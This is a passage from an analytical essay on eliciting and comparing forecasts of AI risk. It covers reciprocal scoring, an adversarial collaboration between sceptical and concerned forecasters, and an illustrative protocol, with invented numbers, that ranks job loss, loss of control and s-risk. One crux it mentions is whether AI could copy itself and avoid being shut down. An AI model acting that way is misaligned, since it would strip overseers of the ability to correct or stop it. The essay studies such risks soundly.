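Predicting the superforecasters' answers worked almost as well as being paid for accuracy, and clearly better than the lottery. This is the best evidence that any of these methods makes forecasts more accurate. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann 2024) notes that participants were predicting a panel they had reason to think was better than they were, rather than a team like their own. The questions were also short-range, and none called for a probability more extreme than 5%. Lehmann cites one study of low-probability events that used a similar rule. Scoring people against the group's combined forecast improved accuracy about as much as scoring them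 against the outcome.

Reciprocal scoring can't correct a bias that everyone expects everyone else to have. If each team thinks the other will overestimate AI risk out of dread, both should submit inflated numbers. Karger and colleagues describe another failure, in which three forecasters win a prize if they all give the same number of future pandemic deaths. They win if they all do serious modelling and answer 500 million, but also if they all do no work and answer zero. If they know that at least one of them always works hard, they can no longer expect to win by doing no work and answering zero, provided they expect hard work to lead everyone to the same answer.

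The method may also penalize people for knowing more than others. Lehmann gives the example of someone whose pay depends on labelling a picture as others do. She recognizes an Iberian lynx but writes "lynx" because few others will know the species. An AI specialist with unusual evidence is in the same position. Karger and colleagues answer that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the evidence, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But anyone who finds it also has to persuade their teammates, or the team's median won't move.

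Rewards can also encourage cheating. In an experiment Lehmann describes, online workers whose pay depended on agreeing with each other soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while workers on a flat fee were more truthful. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check and concluded that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them.

A much simpler method with better support is to tell people that a scoring system will reward honest answers, without explaining how it works. In one experiment that Lehmann reviews, people asked what they would donate said 77% of their earnings, while people making real donations gave 44%. Those told about the scoring system said 47%. This method could help with surveys in which respondents call every AI risk a top priority because doing so has no consequences for them. But the researchers' promise isn't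 always true, and people who find that out may stop believing it.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned forecasters

Working together should reduce disagreement that comes from two groups misunderstanding each other. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents study each other's arguments and jointly look for evidence that would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran one with 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

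| Median judgement | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

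The concerned group's median fell by five percentage points, while the sceptics' hardly moved. Many participants said the project's arguments hadn't caused the changes in their estimates. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

The collaboration was more successful at showing where the groups disagreed. Both expected very capable AI this century, and they gave similar probabilities of severe harm within a thousand years, defined as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. They disagreed mainly about how soon the harm would come. If the sceptics' 30% probability of severe harm were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, about 19 times their 0.12% estimate of existential catastrophe by then. Some of that gap arises because the thousand-year question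 included milder outcomes. Still, someone who heard only the 0.12% figure would badly misjudge how worried the sceptics were, and many of them considered their own figures worryingly high.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points. Another informative question was whether their peers would change their minds. Following peers may be sensible, but it could also start a cascade in which a few people's early changes of mind are counted many times.

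The sceptics put little trust in arguments with many steps, while the concerned group gave them more weight. A commenter on the institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's own account of its position began by claiming that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". Each side could see the other's favoured outcome as the one that needs a long chain of events. If survival needs five safeguards and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the chance of survival is 59%. This calculation has the same faults as one for a long chain leading to disaster, because the safeguards may not be independent and people may find others when one fails. Splitting the scenario into steps wouldn't settle the dispute, because the groups would first have to agree on which outcome to split.

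### Three scenarios, one protocol

An analyst could combine several of these methods in an afternoon. Suppose she wants to compare mass job loss, a loss of control that ends in extinction, and an incidental s-risk in which companies run artificial minds that suffer. She first writes down how much each worries her. Loss of control worries her most, followed by job loss. She ranks the s-risk last because she would rather not think about it.

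She then defines each outcome, sets 2100 as the deadline and measures harm in lost years of life. She counts a year of severe suffering as one lost year and a year out of work as a tenth of one. In her job-loss scenario, 20 million people are out of work for two years. In the extinction scenario, 8 billion people lose an average of 40 years each, not counting future generations. In the s-risk scenario, 10 trillion artificial minds suffer for a century.

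Her probability for job loss is 50%. For loss of control she first writes 3%, then splits it into steps: an 80% chance that AI becomes capable enough, a 10% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 12.5% chance that everyone dies as a result. These multiply to 1%. She looks for other routes to the same outcome, finds none she takes seriously, and uses 1%. For the s-risk she writes 1 in 10 billion, because she thinks nobody would pay to keep such minds running. She is 99.9% sure of that argument, and if it is wrong, her estimate would be 1 in 10,000. The formula weights the two estimates by her confidence in the argument, which raises her overall estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

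Last, she estimates what share of each risk an extra $100 million would remove. All the numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Probability | Lost years if it happens | Expected lost years | Share removed | Lost years averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 50% | 4 million | 2 million | 1% | 20,000 |
| Loss of control | 1% | 320 billion | 3.2 billion | 0.01% | 320,000 |
| Incidental s-risk | 1 in 10 million | 1 quadrillion | 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 |

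Loss of control still ranks first, but the s-risk moves ahead of job loss. Loss of control has 1,600 times the expected harm of job loss, but spending the money on it does only 16 times as much good because it removes a much smaller share of the risk. If she added 7% for lack of consent, as the Environmental Protection Agency did for arsenic, the order would stay the same.

Her probabilities matter far more. With the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million for AI extinction, spending on loss of control would avert about one lost year and rank last. With Baumann's minimum of 0.1% for s-risks, spending on the s-risk would avert 1 billion lost years and rank far above everything else. If she ignores any probability below one in a million, the s-risk drops out. The protocol lets her and a colleague who ranks the risks differently find the number they disagree about, though it hasn't made her estimates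 more accurate. A bare ranking of worries wouldn't have shown whether they disagreed about facts, values or what spending can achieve.

The table below sets out how strong the evidence is for each method, counting only tests against known outcomes as evidence of accuracy.

| Method | Does it change answers? | Does it make them more accurate? | Main way it backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | Probably, but the Delphi lists had different raters | Untested for AI risks | People ignore the numbers when setting priorities |
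| Delphi rounds | Unclear in the 2026 study | Untested there | Shared bias looks like consensus |
| Side-by-side comparison | Probably | Untested for AI risks | The choice and order of items steer answers |
| Reference scales | Yes, perhaps enormously | Some evidence for finer scales in geopolitics, none for tiny probabilities | Familiar events act as anchors |
| Splitting a scenario | Yes | Weak and mixed evidence | Lists of causes inflate, long chains deflate |
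| Argument-soundness formula | Yes, by arithmetic | Valid in principle, but depends on guesses | Dread sets the fallback probability |
| Reciprocal scoring | Yes | Moderate evidence, from short-range questions | Collusion, shared bias, ignored expertise |
| Promise that honesty pays | Yes | Good evidence for reports about oneself | People lose trust if the promise is false |
| Adversarial collaboration | Very little | Unknown, as most of its questions resolve in 2030 | Participants follow their peers |
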